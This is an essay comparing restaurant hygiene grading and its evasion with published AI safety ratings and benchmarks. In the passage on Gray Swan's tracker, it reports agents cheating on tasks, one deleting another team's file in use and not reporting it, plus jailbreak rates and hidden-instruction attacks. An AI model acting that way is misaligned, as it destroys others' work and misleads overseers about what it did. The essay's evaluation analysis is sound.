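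King County, by contrast, became the first American county to use four inspections instead of one when it introduced its signs in 2017, according to Covington Reporter's *King County is once again at the forefront of food safety* (2017). Restaurant owners and other residents had asked for this at public meetings because they thought it would be fairer. Becky Elias, who ran the county's food programme, pointed out in Food Safety News' *Seattle's King County Venturing Into Uncharted Territory With New Restaurant Grading System* that a restaurant might have an off-day.

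The county chose four based on its own records. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* reports that, as past inspections were added to the prediction one at a time, each helped a little less than the one before, and the benefit levelled off sharply after four or five.

They also tested whether recent inspections deserve more weight. They matched restaurants that had received the same two scores in opposite orders, one improving and the other getting worse, and compared their third scores. In seven of nine years there was no statistically significant difference, and in the other two the gap was less than one and a half points. The latest inspection, the only one most cities post, was hardly more informative about the next score than the inspection before it.

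Repeat violations were also a poor predictor of later inspection results. From 2006 to 2012, restaurants that had committed the same violation twice generally did no worse at the third inspection than others with equal scores. In 2013 and 2014 they did about two points worse. But around 2013 the county gave inspectors tablets that made a restaurant's history easier to see, and the researchers suspect that inspectors were then harder on restaurants they knew to be repeat offenders.

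The county counts only critical violations towards the average. These relate more directly to illness, and in the peer review trial's 378 joint visits, inspectors agreed about them more often than about minor ones.

Ho has suggested going further and printing the chance that a restaurant would earn an A if inspected on a future day. By the simple odds above, many New York restaurants with an A would have had to display about 37%.

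The main drawback of a longer record is that the rating reacts slowly. King County inspects restaurants between one and three times a year, so four inspections can cover from just over a year to about four years. If a restaurant gets no critical points at three inspections and 40 at the fourth, because its refrigerator has broken down and nobody has noticed, its average is 10, the same as that of a restaurant that gets 10 points every time. In the county's data, the order of ordinary scores doesn't seem to matter much, but a customer deciding where to eat tonight would want to know about the broken refrigerator.

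King County gives its lowest rating, "needs to improve", to any restaurant that it has closed in the last 90 days or that needed several return inspections, whatever its average. A closure used to count for a year, according to King County's *Food safety rating system*. The shorter period lets owners regain a good rating sooner, but it gives customers less time to learn about the closure.

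## How do businesses hide, avoid or forge grades?

An accurate grade doesn't help customers who never see it. An owner with a bad grade may hide the card, keep displaying an older, better one, or bribe the inspector to change it. In some places owners can legally hide a grade because they don't have to display it. AI developers are similarly free to decide much of what they publish about safety.

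### Why silence should give a bad restaurant away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument, which economists call unravelling, that voluntary display could be enough. Suppose five restaurants have hygiene scores of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Customers can't see the kitchens, but they know that every restaurant has a score and could post it for free. They judge a restaurant that doesn't post its score by the average score of all the restaurants that don't.

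| Restaurants still silent | Score customers expect from them | Who gains by posting |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 80 | 100 and 90 |
| 80, 70, 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 70, 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | Nobody |

The two cleanest restaurants post their grades because customers would otherwise assume they were average. The restaurants that haven't posted then look worse, so the next cleanest posts too, and so on until only the dirtiest is left. Customers can work out its grade from the fact that it hasn't posted one, so the city wouldn't need a law requiring restaurants to display their grades.

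If posting costs something, the process stops earlier. Suppose it costs an owner as much as an eight-point drop in customers' estimate of the restaurant's score. The restaurant with 70 would gain only five points by posting, so it stays silent, as does the one with 60. Boyan Jovanovic, another economist, showed in 1982 that with a cost like this, a business discloses if and only if its quality is above a certain level.

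The argument also depends on customers being suspicious when a business withholds its grade, and people often aren't. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a laboratory experiment in which senders could withhold unfavourable facts from receivers. The receivers remained too optimistic about what the senders left out. When senders had two facts to disclose instead of one, they revealed more bad news. They expected receivers to be more suspicious if a fact was missing, but the receivers were not.

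### Opting out in Maricopa County

Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, introduced voluntary grades in October 2011. Before each routine inspection, the inspector asks the manager whether the restaurant wants a letter grade from A to D. If the manager agrees, the county puts the grade on its website and gives the restaurant a card, which it can display or throw away. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating" instead.

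The county publishes every violation whether or not a restaurant posts its grade, along with the chart that converts violations into letters. A determined customer can work out any restaurant's grade with one more click and some arithmetic. Conditions are unusually good for unravelling, since the information is reliable, posting is free and the website shows which restaurants have declined to post.

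Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, examined about 65,000 routine inspections under a new system that let restaurants choose whether to post their letter grades. Only 58% of the inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants agreed to post 66% of A grades, 49% of Bs, and 30% of Cs and Ds.

Better restaurants were more likely to post, as one would expect if posting has some downside. But about half of the restaurants that declined would have received an A, so a customer who avoided every "not participating" restaurant would have missed many clean ones.

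Among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest were also less likely to post their grade. About 60% of those with no violations at their most recent inspection had agreed to a letter grade, compared with 67% of those with a few minor violations. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignalling, which means showing confidence by not boasting. A strong job candidate may leave good exam marks off an application and rely on excellent references, while a middling candidate can't take that risk. Similarly, a very clean restaurant with good reviews may leave posting hygiene grades to competitors who need the help. *False Modesty* uses the same restaurants to argue that customers may take boasting about good news as a bad sign.

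Among restaurants that got an A, those that declined had steadier records than those that agreed. Some managers may simply have feared a B, since they had to decide before the inspection, but that fear would produce the reverse. The pattern also remained when Bederson and colleagues allowed for chain membership and Yelp reviews, from which customers may already know which restaurants are good.

Countersignalling might explain the seven-point gap between the two kinds of A, but not why a third of the restaurants with the weaker A also declined. Some of the reasons were probably mundane. For example, the owner may have been out when the inspector asked, and the restaurant got no letter unless somebody said yes. Restaurants that had declined at one inspection also declined at the next 71% of the time.

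Even fewer restaurants displayed their grades on the premises. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood. Managers at 21 had agreed to an online letter grade, but only seven had put up the card, and all seven had an A. None of the six with a B or C had put theirs up, so diners at these restaurants would have seen only As. The sample is very small and covers a single neighbourhood.

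There is no sign that the voluntary grades made kitchens cleaner. Violations per inspection had been falling since 2007 and kept falling at about the same pace after the county introduced the letters. But the county revised its food code at the same time, so the comparison is rough.

AI ratings have a similar gap. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index did not return its questionnaire. Some may have had something to hide, and others may not have bothered to answer. A reader can't tell which, and the example of Maricopa's restaurants suggests that assuming the worst of all four would be a mistake.

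### One scheme, three nations

England, Wales and Northern Ireland share a hygiene rating scheme but differ on whether businesses must display their ratings. Local officers rate each food business from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"), and the business gets a sticker. Wales made display compulsory in November 2013 and Northern Ireland did so in October 2016, but it is still voluntary in England.

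The Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme with local councils, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in late 2025.

| | England | Northern Ireland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display rule | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Sticker visible from outside | 65% | 87% | 90% |
| Sticker visible only from inside | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No sticker | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Businesses rated 0 to 2 showing a sticker | 1 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 19 |

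In England, 81% of businesses with a rating of 5 displayed their sticker, compared with 51% of those with a 4 and 29% of those with a 3. In Wales and Northern Ireland, where the law requires businesses to display their ratings, the rating made little difference to whether they did. The law therefore matters most for businesses with lower ratings, which are the ones customers would most like to know about, although the shoppers who checked for stickers visited few businesses with very low ratings.

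As in Maricopa, a missing sticker in England is only weak evidence of a bad rating. About 77% of the English businesses in the agency's survey had a 5, the top rating, and about 3% of all English businesses have a 2 or lower. Out of 100 typical businesses, 30 show no sticker. By these figures, about 15 of those 30 have a 5, and only two or three have a 2 or lower. A customer who sees no sticker should still be more cautious, since the chance of a 2 or lower rises from 3% to about 8%.

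About a quarter of English owners who didn't display a sticker told the agency they had nowhere suitable to put it, and 18% said they had never received one. But when asked what would change their minds, they most often said a higher rating. Nearly half of English businesses considered only a 5 good enough to display, and fewer than 2% would have been content to show a 2 or below.

English law does not require businesses to display their ratings, but Food Safety News (2019) reported that just under a third of English businesses said they displayed theirs because they believed it did. Some of them might not display their ratings if they knew they had a choice.

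Changes over time also suggest that compulsory display works, but that its effect is smaller than the current gap between Northern Ireland and England. In 2015, the year before Northern Ireland's rule took effect, the Food Standards Agency found stickers at 68% of businesses there and 57% in England. By 2025, the figure had risen by 24 points in Northern Ireland and 13 in England, which suggests that the law added about 11 points. This estimate is crude because the two nations have different kinds of food business and Northern Ireland, starting from a higher level, had less room to improve.

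A display law also covers only the places it names. In Wales, nearly every business has a sticker in its window, but only 8% of those with a website showed their rating on it. In Northern Ireland, 2% did. Among the Welsh businesses that took orders through their own website or social media pages, 29% showed the rating on at least one of them. Customers ordering online could easily miss a rating they would see at the door.

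### Hidden cards and convenient categories

Owners who must display a grade can still make it hard to read. Ho describes New York restaurants that hid their cards or let them fade. He also reports that some shops registered as supermarkets, which kept them out of the city's grading scheme.

Hiding a grade card can be worth the risk. Going by the Los Angeles figures, a B would cost an average restaurant roughly $6,500 in revenue. New York's fine for hiding the card is $1,000, so if customers didn't notice it was missing, officials would have to catch the restaurant seven times in six months before the fines exceeded the lost revenue.

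But customers are more likely to notice a missing card where every other restaurant has one. A blank window is unusual in Cardiff, where display is compulsory, but in London, where it is voluntary, it might belong to an excellent restaurant whose owner lost the sticker. Compulsory display therefore makes a blank window more informative, as the unravelling argument requires.

Registering as a different kind of business is harder for customers to detect, because the shop has no grade to display and so isn't breaking the display rule. Cities differ on which businesses they grade, and some include delis and grocery stores that serve ready-to-eat food. A city can prevent this kind of avoidance by deciding which businesses to grade based on what they sell, not what they call themselves. Nobody seems to have counted how many New York shops avoided grading this way, or how many restaurants hid their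 cards.

### Old stickers in English windows

The best measurement of false grades comes from England. In October and November 2025, the Food Standards Agency sent shoppers to 413 English businesses rated 0, 1 or 2. Most showed no sticker, and only one of the 71 stickers on display matched the business's current rating.

| Sticker on display at a business rated 0 to 2 | Share of the 71 |
|---|---|
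| 5 | 42% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 3% |
| "Awaiting inspection" | 7% |

The false stickers were easy to see, and 92% of all the stickers on these premises were visible from the street. A customer in England standing outside a business with a very low rating would therefore usually see no rating, sometimes a good one, and almost never the true one.

The agency looked up the businesses' past ratings and found that most of these stickers appeared to be genuine ones from an earlier inspection. Leaving an old sticker up is much easier than forging one, and it gives the owner a better excuse.

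Some owners display the wrong rating out of carelessness. In the main audit of all three nations, 62 businesses displayed something that did not match their rating. Nine of them had a 5, and eight of those displayed a 4, making themselves look worse than they were. But the most common mismatch, at 23 businesses, was displaying a 5 when the rating was a 4. If carelessness were the only cause, we would expect businesses whose rating had risen to leave old stickers up as often as those whose rating had fallen. The imbalance is more suspicious because far more businesses have a 5 than a 4.

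Compulsory display seems to improve the accuracy of stickers as well as their visibility. In the main audit, 20 businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland with ratings of 2 or below displayed a sticker, and at least 15 showed the correct one. The numbers are small, but that proportion is far higher than one in 71. Displaying an invalid sticker is an offence in Wales, and councils can issue a fixed penalty of £200.

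In each nation, 95% of the stickers on display matched the official record, and a few of the rest may have been waiting for a routine update. But the mismatches were concentrated among businesses with poor hygiene, where a false sticker does the most harm.

Forgery in the strict sense, printing or altering a card, is harder to measure. A few of the English stickers that the agency could not match to an earlier inspection may have been forged, but the agency gives no figure. There appears to be no published count for American cities either. Forgery may well be rare, since an old card is usually enough to hide a worse grade, but this is a guess.

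### Paying the inspector

An owner can also try to buy a genuine grade card from an inspector. Ho notes that prosecutors charged 28 of New York's 70 inspectors with extortion in 1988. The city did not post letter grades then, so inspectors could evidently demand money just by threatening fines and closures. In Los Angeles, which introduced letter grades in 1998, a camera recorded an inspector saying, "It's going to cost $200 to get an 'A.'"

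At that price, the bribe would have been a bargain, since a B cost the average restaurant about $13,000 a year in revenue.

Neither case shows how common bribery is, and nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how many grades owners have bought. The New York charges involved one department before it used grades, and the Los Angeles recording involved one inspector. Score records can't show how often bribery happens, because a score rounded up out of kindness looks the same as one rounded up for money. The owner and the inspector also both have a reason to keep quiet.

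Los Angeles moved its inspectors around the county so they wouldn't become too familiar with the owners, and it opened a public hotline for complaints. A new inspector can't easily rely on an arrangement made by the last one. An inspector who asks every owner for $200 could still do so under rotation, but would have to ask more strangers, any of whom might call the hotline.

### Making a false grade easy to catch

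The simplest protection is a public register. Anybody can look up a British food business's rating on the Food Standards Agency's website, and doing so would have exposed all 70 of the false English stickers. But most people standing outside a takeaway have no reason to doubt the sticker. Wales makes checking somewhat easier by requiring takeaway menus to explain how to find the rating and staff to tell customers the rating if they ask.

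A scannable code on the card would let customers check a rating more quickly. If the code opened the official record, a three-year-old sticker would lead to today's rating, which would solve the most common problem in England. The code would be less effective against a careful forger, who could print one that leads to a copy of the official website. Customers would then have to notice the wrong web address. An official app that accepts only genuine codes would be safer, though fewer people would use it.

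Cities can also stop owners from simply leaving an old card up. In Los Angeles, the inspector posts the new card before leaving, so the owner would have to put the old one back deliberately. A large expiry date on the card would also help, if inspectors came before that date. Low ratings can change quickly. The Food Standards Agency had to drop 52 businesses from its audit because they had improved to a 3 or better after the sample was selected but before the visit.

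Spot checks catch what customers overlook, and they are cheap because an official can read a sticker from the pavement without inspecting the kitchen. They are also more reliable than asking owners. In the agency's telephone survey, 86% of English businesses said they displayed their rating where customers could see it, but the shoppers found stickers at only 70%.

These measures check whether the card matches the inspection record. They can't detect a record that is wrong because the inspector was lenient or the owner paid for the result. Finding those errors requires another inspection of the kitchen.

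### False certificates in the technology industry

Technology companies also display marks of compliance, mostly to persuade business customers that they handle data safely. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now offer a joint certificate for AI systems and agents. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems.

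Certificates like this can go out of date just as hygiene stickers do. In January 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, announced settlements with twelve companies that had continued to claim certification under Safe Harbor after their certifications lapsed. Safe Harbor was a scheme for moving personal data from the European Union to the United States. The companies included BitTorrent, which makes file-sharing software, and Level 3, which ran internet networks. The commission did not accuse them of mishandling anyone's data. The US Department of Commerce published a list of certified companies, so anyone who checked it could have discovered the lapses.

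A case later that year was more serious because the fault lay with the certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it rechecked the holders every year. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these annual checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. A customer who checked one of these seals would have found it genuine, since TRUSTe had issued it. The customer would have needed access to TRUSTe's files to discover that nobody had rechecked the website.

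An AI company could display a forged or expired certificate, or a certifier could skip its checks. A public list of certificates with expiry dates would expose the first problem. An outsider would have to repeat some of the checks to catch the second, as when King County sent independent inspectors into restaurants its own staff had already rated.

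## Have published safety ratings changed what AI developers do?

Outside ratings have probably persuaded some AI companies to publish more about their work. There is much less evidence that the ratings have changed how companies build, test or release models. No rater can fine a company or shut it down, so any effect must come through reputation, customers, staff or lawmakers. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in December 2025 that "U.S. AI companies remain less regulated than restaurants", according to The American Bazaar.

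### Who rates AI, and how

| Rating | What it grades | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Index* | Companies' safety practices | A nonprofit that also campaigns on AI policy |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much companies disclose | University researchers, mainly at Stanford |
| SaferAI's ratings | Companies' published safety frameworks | A nonprofit that specialises in risk management |
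| Common Sense Media's ratings | Products that children and families use | An advocacy group |
| AILuminate | Models' answers to hazardous prompts | MLCommons, an industry consortium |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models' behaviour on safety tests | Gray Swan, a security company |

The raters that grade companies work mostly from documents. SaferAI reads safety frameworks, in which a company sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and its evidence, although its own reviewers do the scoring. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

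*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. This Stanford index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

AILuminate and the Gray Swan tracker test the models themselves, which is closer to inspecting a kitchen. For AILuminate, testers send a model thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and count the unacceptable answers. In the first full version, from December 2024, a model was rated "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers were unacceptable, and no model met that standard. The lower grades were based on how a model compared with two small, freely available models. "Good" meant that it gave roughly as many unacceptable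 answers as those two, which few customers would guess from the word.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, is the newest of the six. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. One test measures how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats on ordinary work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

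| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps may be due to chance. There are only 25 scenarios, and the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

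Google has models near both ends of the ranking, so a customer would learn little about either from a single grade for Google. The ranking also depends on the hazard. In another test, where attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, the newest Gemini models were among the most resistant.

Even a low failure rate can be misleading if attackers can keep trying. In Gray Swan's test of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with Astra and 95% with Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and some requests are harder than others, but Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

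### Who pays the raters

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies Gray Swan helps. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, also sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn contest, in which people compete to trick AI models.

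The results don't look bought, since Google has the worst cheating rate despite being a Gray Swan client. But a company that hires Gray Swan before a release may get useful practice for the public tests. Nvidia is also helping Gray Swan write twelve more benchmarks, although the tracker covers Nvidia's own models.

MLCommons has a similar problem, since its members include companies whose models it grades. Those companies have the expertise to write good tests, but also an interest in tests their models can pass.

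The Future of Life Institute relies on donations, including a very large one from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and keeps their individual grades confidential. Its political aims are a bigger concern than its funding. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can lose credit for disagreeing with its rater about policy, though this is only one of ten indicators in one of the six areas.

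### More disclosure, then less

The Stanford index provides the best evidence that a rating has changed what AI companies do.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected information on six |

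Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies answering questions. On average, they published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company from the first edition disclosed something new. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

Companies could disclose some of the new information without changing how they worked. Several, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. These disclosures still count as an effect of the index, because it exists to get such facts published. Wan and colleagues also report that companies set up internal processes to prepare their answers, a small change in practice linked directly to the rating.

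The average fell back by about 17 points in 2025, for three possible reasons. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies that scored badly, and some of the old companies had become more secretive.

Six companies that had been scored before also lost points, which the addition of new companies can't explain. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators alone could easily account for the smallest of these losses. Mistral and Anthropic also did not submit a report in 2025, so some of their losses may reflect the missing report rather than a change in policy. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their large losses look more like a real retreat.

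The clearest retreat was by AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It still had one of the three highest scores in 2025. A rating gives a company little reason to keep disclosing something if the company can stop without falling far in the ratings.

The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Los Angeles restaurant owners had a similar reason to stop improving once they had an A, but these companies seem content with a score closer to a C.

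The index may have had more influence through legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act incorporated the 2023 edition in its transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and so did a bill in the US Congress. Their claim calls for some caution because the index is their own project. But a legal duty to disclose would bind a company even after it stopped caring about its score.

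### Two years of Cs

The highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* was a C in December 2024 and has been a C+ in every edition since, including the latest in July 2026. Most of the changes have been among the lower grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
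| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Some of these changes mean very little. The institute converts letters into numbers, with a C+ worth 2.3 points and a D− worth 0.7. OpenAI scored 2.28 and xAI 0.65, so both narrowly missed a better letter. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Scores based on seven people's opinions aren't precise to two hundredths of a point. But the institute publishes the scores beside the letters, so readers can see these narrow misses.

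The questionnaire also affects the grades. Returning it is one of the indicators, and a company's answers can earn credit on other indicators by revealing practices it has not made public. In 2026 xAI failed for the first time to return the questionnaire, and its grade fell.

Paperwork was only part of the reason for xAI's fall. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. The company received an F for current harms. This is a serious failing whether or not it is new, but a revised method can lower a grade even if the company's conduct hasn't changed.

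Meta's small rise looks more like a real improvement. It published a more detailed safety framework, and it began paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. However, the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta may well have done the same without a grade.

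Whistleblowing policies provide a better test, because the institute asked for a specific change. In its July 2025 edition, it noted that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it advised Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic had done so by July 2026. The grade may have contributed, but so may SB 53, a law California passed in the meantime to protect whistleblowers at large AI developers.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is another case where it is hard to tell whether a rating changed what a developer did. Common Sense Media judged such companion apps an unacceptable risk for children in April 2025. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, and grieving parents had already sued it. The rating may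 have contributed to that pressure, but the lawsuits alone could explain the decision.

AI models have also become harder to trick since Gray Swan began publishing the results of its contests. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually break even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day, and that developers have since made their models much more robust. This change in the products matters more than a longer disclosure form. But the public results may have added little incentive to make it, because companies also pay for private tests and their customers don't want an agent that a stranger can hijack with hidden text.

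The strongest evidence against a large effect is that companies withdrew safety commitments while the institute was grading them. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached agreed danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

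Anthropic kept its C+ and received the highest mark for its safety framework, a B−, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined such frameworks throughout the industry. The institute tells reviewers to grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve. But they consider many things, so a company can make up for a broken promise by doing well in other areas.

Averaging makes this worse. Anthropic's overall grade combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for preparing for extreme risks from future systems. The index has no equivalent of closing a restaurant over a single hazard.

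### The safety team's argument for more money

Tegmark has described how grades could work even if no customer reads them. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024), he said the purpose was "not to shame anybody". He hoped the grades would give companies a reason to improve, as rankings do for universities, and strengthen the employees who already care about safety. Without outside pressure, colleagues may see a safety researcher as a nuisance who slows everyone down. If the company's public grade depends on that researcher's work, the researcher can more easily ask for staff and money.

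Safety ratings plausibly help employees who already want improvements to argue for them. Similarly, a restaurant manager who takes pride in the kitchen and wants an A can use the threat of a B to persuade the owner to repair the refrigerator. This would also explain why a company might publish a whistleblowing policy, since someone on the staff probably already wanted to publish one and the rating gave them a deadline.

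But Tegmark heads the organisation that issues the grades, and his argument describes what he hopes will happen. Researchers could test it by checking whether safety teams grew faster after a bad grade, or by asking staff whether they had used the grade in an argument about budgets. Grades could also draw money away from safety teams, because a company that cares about its grade might spend the money on staff to fill in the questionnaire instead.

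In the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) presents the questionnaire as a success for transparency because five leading companies took part. That is a fair claim, but taking part doesn't show that any of the five became safer.

### What the companies object to

Google DeepMind's main objection to the ratings in July 2025 was that they did not take account of all its safety work. The Future of Life Institute largely accepts this criticism. It admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

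The objection is weaker because companies can answer it. The institute sends them a questionnaire, and they could let independent auditors check their claims without publishing the details. Yet the institute's reviewers say almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies that withhold evidence can't reasonably complain that the grade ignores it, just as a restaurant owner couldn't after refusing to let the inspector into the kitchen.

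A low grade can also be higher than a company deserves, because the institute accepts companies' reports without checking them. A developer that exaggerates its testing could get a better grade than a more honest competitor.

Readers can also misunderstand what a grade means. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) is about Anthropic, which came first in the index, and a reported link between its technology and an attack on a school in Iran that killed about 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. The institute's reviewers had given the company a C+ and criticised its military work, but headline writers can easily turn first place with a C+ into "safest". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

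### Do customers switch?

The best evidence from restaurants is Jin and Leslie's sales comparison, which worked because restaurants got their grade cards at different times. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, all on the same day, so even with perfect sales figures it would be hard to separate the effect of a bad grade from that of a new model, a price cut or a scandal.

Neither the institute's index nor the Stanford one measures whether users or business buyers change supplier. The three highest scorers on the Stanford index in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points, and all sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate customers may ask detailed questions before they sign a contract, so these companies may already have the answers written down. That would be an effect of the customers' questions rather than of the rating. Smaller business suppliers may also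 have fewer secrets that competitors want.

Gray Swan's tracker is a better place to look for businesses switching models. It covers 78 models released at different times, and a business that uses one model can often replace it easily. Researchers could compare how much businesses used each model before and after its result appeared, using models without a result yet as a control group. They could start with the cheating test, because a business loses money when its agent deletes the wrong file. Customers have less personal reason to avoid a model that might help somebody else make a weapon, so they are unlikely to put much pressure on developers over that risk by themselves.

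### Grade inflation in AI tests

No company has received an A in the *AI Safety Index*, so its overall grades don't have San Diego's problem of too many A's. The tests that raters rely on are more vulnerable to a similar bunching of high scores.

A test saturates when nearly every model gets close to the best possible score. It may still identify a very bad model, but it no longer distinguishes between the good ones. The institute's grades for current harms draw on several standard safety benchmarks, and its reviewers warned that passing them showed little more than "basic functionality". Gray Swan's cheating test separates most models well today, but OpenAI's two best scores, 0.8% and 1.1%, leave almost no room for improvement. If other developers catch up, the top scores will be as little help to customers choosing a model as restaurant grades are on a street where every restaurant has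 an A.

High scores on a saturated test may be accurate, if models really have stopped doing what the test looks for. They may also be inflated because developers trained their models on the questions or on very similar ones. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Training on the test is an easy way to raise the score, but it may not make the model any safer.

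Raters can write harder tests much faster than a city can rewrite its food code. But harder tests make scores difficult to compare over time, as the Stanford researchers found when they changed their indicators. For one edition, a rater could run both the old and new tests on the same models to show how much of any drop in scores came from the new test.

### Entering 27 times and showing the best result

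Developers can also improve a score by choosing which attempts the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, studied Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks chatbots by having people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The ranking measures what people like, not safety, but it is very influential. The Future of Life Institute used it to help decide which companies to grade.

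Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed the paper's conclusions.

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each version's score up or down, typically by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Second visits raised the share of As in the same way in the imaginary inspection lottery. Fresh votes after release should gradually correct the score, but by then the developer will already have received favourable headlines.

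In practice the versions are not identical, and choosing the best of several is a normal way to develop a product. The ranking becomes misleading when only some companies can do this, or when the public doesn't know how many versions each company tried. A developer could do the same with a safety test.

Gray Swan's public tests have some protection against this, since its researchers choose when to test and they publish every result. Its contests also hide the models' names from the people attacking them. But Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers. It would help if the tracker stated how many earlier versions of each model Gray Swan had tested privately.

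### Safer, or just more capable?

A model's safety score can rise because the model has become generally more capable. Ren and colleagues tested how common this was in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined models' results on many ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also did well on safety tests.

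More capable models have scored higher on many safety tests. A test of truthfulness, for example, may include questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. A model that knows more facts will do better on it, even if it is just as likely to lie. The developer can then advertise the higher score as progress on safety, even if all it did was build a more capable model.

The link isn't always a fault in the test. A model that understands medicine better may give fewer dangerous answers by accident, and the patient still benefits. But such a test gives a developer no extra reason to spend money on safety. Similarly, if a hygiene grade depended mainly on how expensive the kitchen was, wealthy restaurants would get As without changing anything, and the grade would be a poor measure of whether staff washed their hands.

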